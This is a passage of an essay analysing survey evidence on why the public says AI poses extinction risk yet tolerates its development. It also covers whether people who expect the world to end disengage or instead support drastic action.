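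The fifth explanation is that people weigh a risk they consider small against benefits they can see. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 1% and also hope that AI will find a treatment for their daughter's illness. If this explanation is right, people who expect larger benefits will tolerate more risk, and they will support development less if their estimate of the risk rises. The 31% of Politico's respondents who wanted development to continue gave its benefits as the reason. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI, given its potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

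However, more than half of the country expects AI to do more harm than good in daily life, and a "significant" risk isn't a small one. The explanation can still hold for many of these people if they separate their own use from AI in general. A student may think that AI is ruining universities and still use it for an essay, because refusing would mean losing the help without reducing the harm.

Private benefit and a sense of powerlessness are enough to explain everyday use of AI, which leaves little for numbness to explain. The explanation that best fits the issue's low priority in voting is that agreeing with a warning in a poll takes little commitment. Numbness may also have been present, but polls like these could not have detected it because none of them measured how much people felt.

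### People who expect the end

A more pessimistic version of the claim is that people who come to expect the end of the world will give up, and might stop voting, saving and caring what governments do. In a 2026 study, the social psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans and found that about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw greater risk in global dangers. Those who thought it was near were also more likely to support drastic action to prevent these dangers. If expecting the end made people disengage, the strongest believers should have been the least interested in acting. The finding also fits poorly with the theory from health research that frightened people avoid a subject when they see no effective response. Either these believers thought something could still be done,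 or hopelessness did not stop them from wanting to try.

The survey can't show that expecting the end causes people to support government action. Alarming news may lead a person both to expect disaster and to want governments to act. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which would also create the correlation. Support could even lead to the expectation, since an activist who has spent years demanding emergency measures may come to believe that time is short.

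Denial would produce the same correlation. Someone who can't bear to think about the end of the world will say that it isn't near and see no need for drastic action. Billet's result is therefore evidence against the claim that belief in a near end leads to apathy, but not against the claim that fear prevents people from believing the end is near.

Some of the 470 may have been thinking only of the collapse of civilisation, and supporting drastic action in a survey requires no more of a respondent than supporting guardrails. Others may have lost all interest in the future while a larger number became more determined. Controlled studies of extinction warnings are a better guide to cause and effect because researchers chose at random who read the warnings, but most ended too early to show whether people who continue to expect extinction keep wanting to prevent it.
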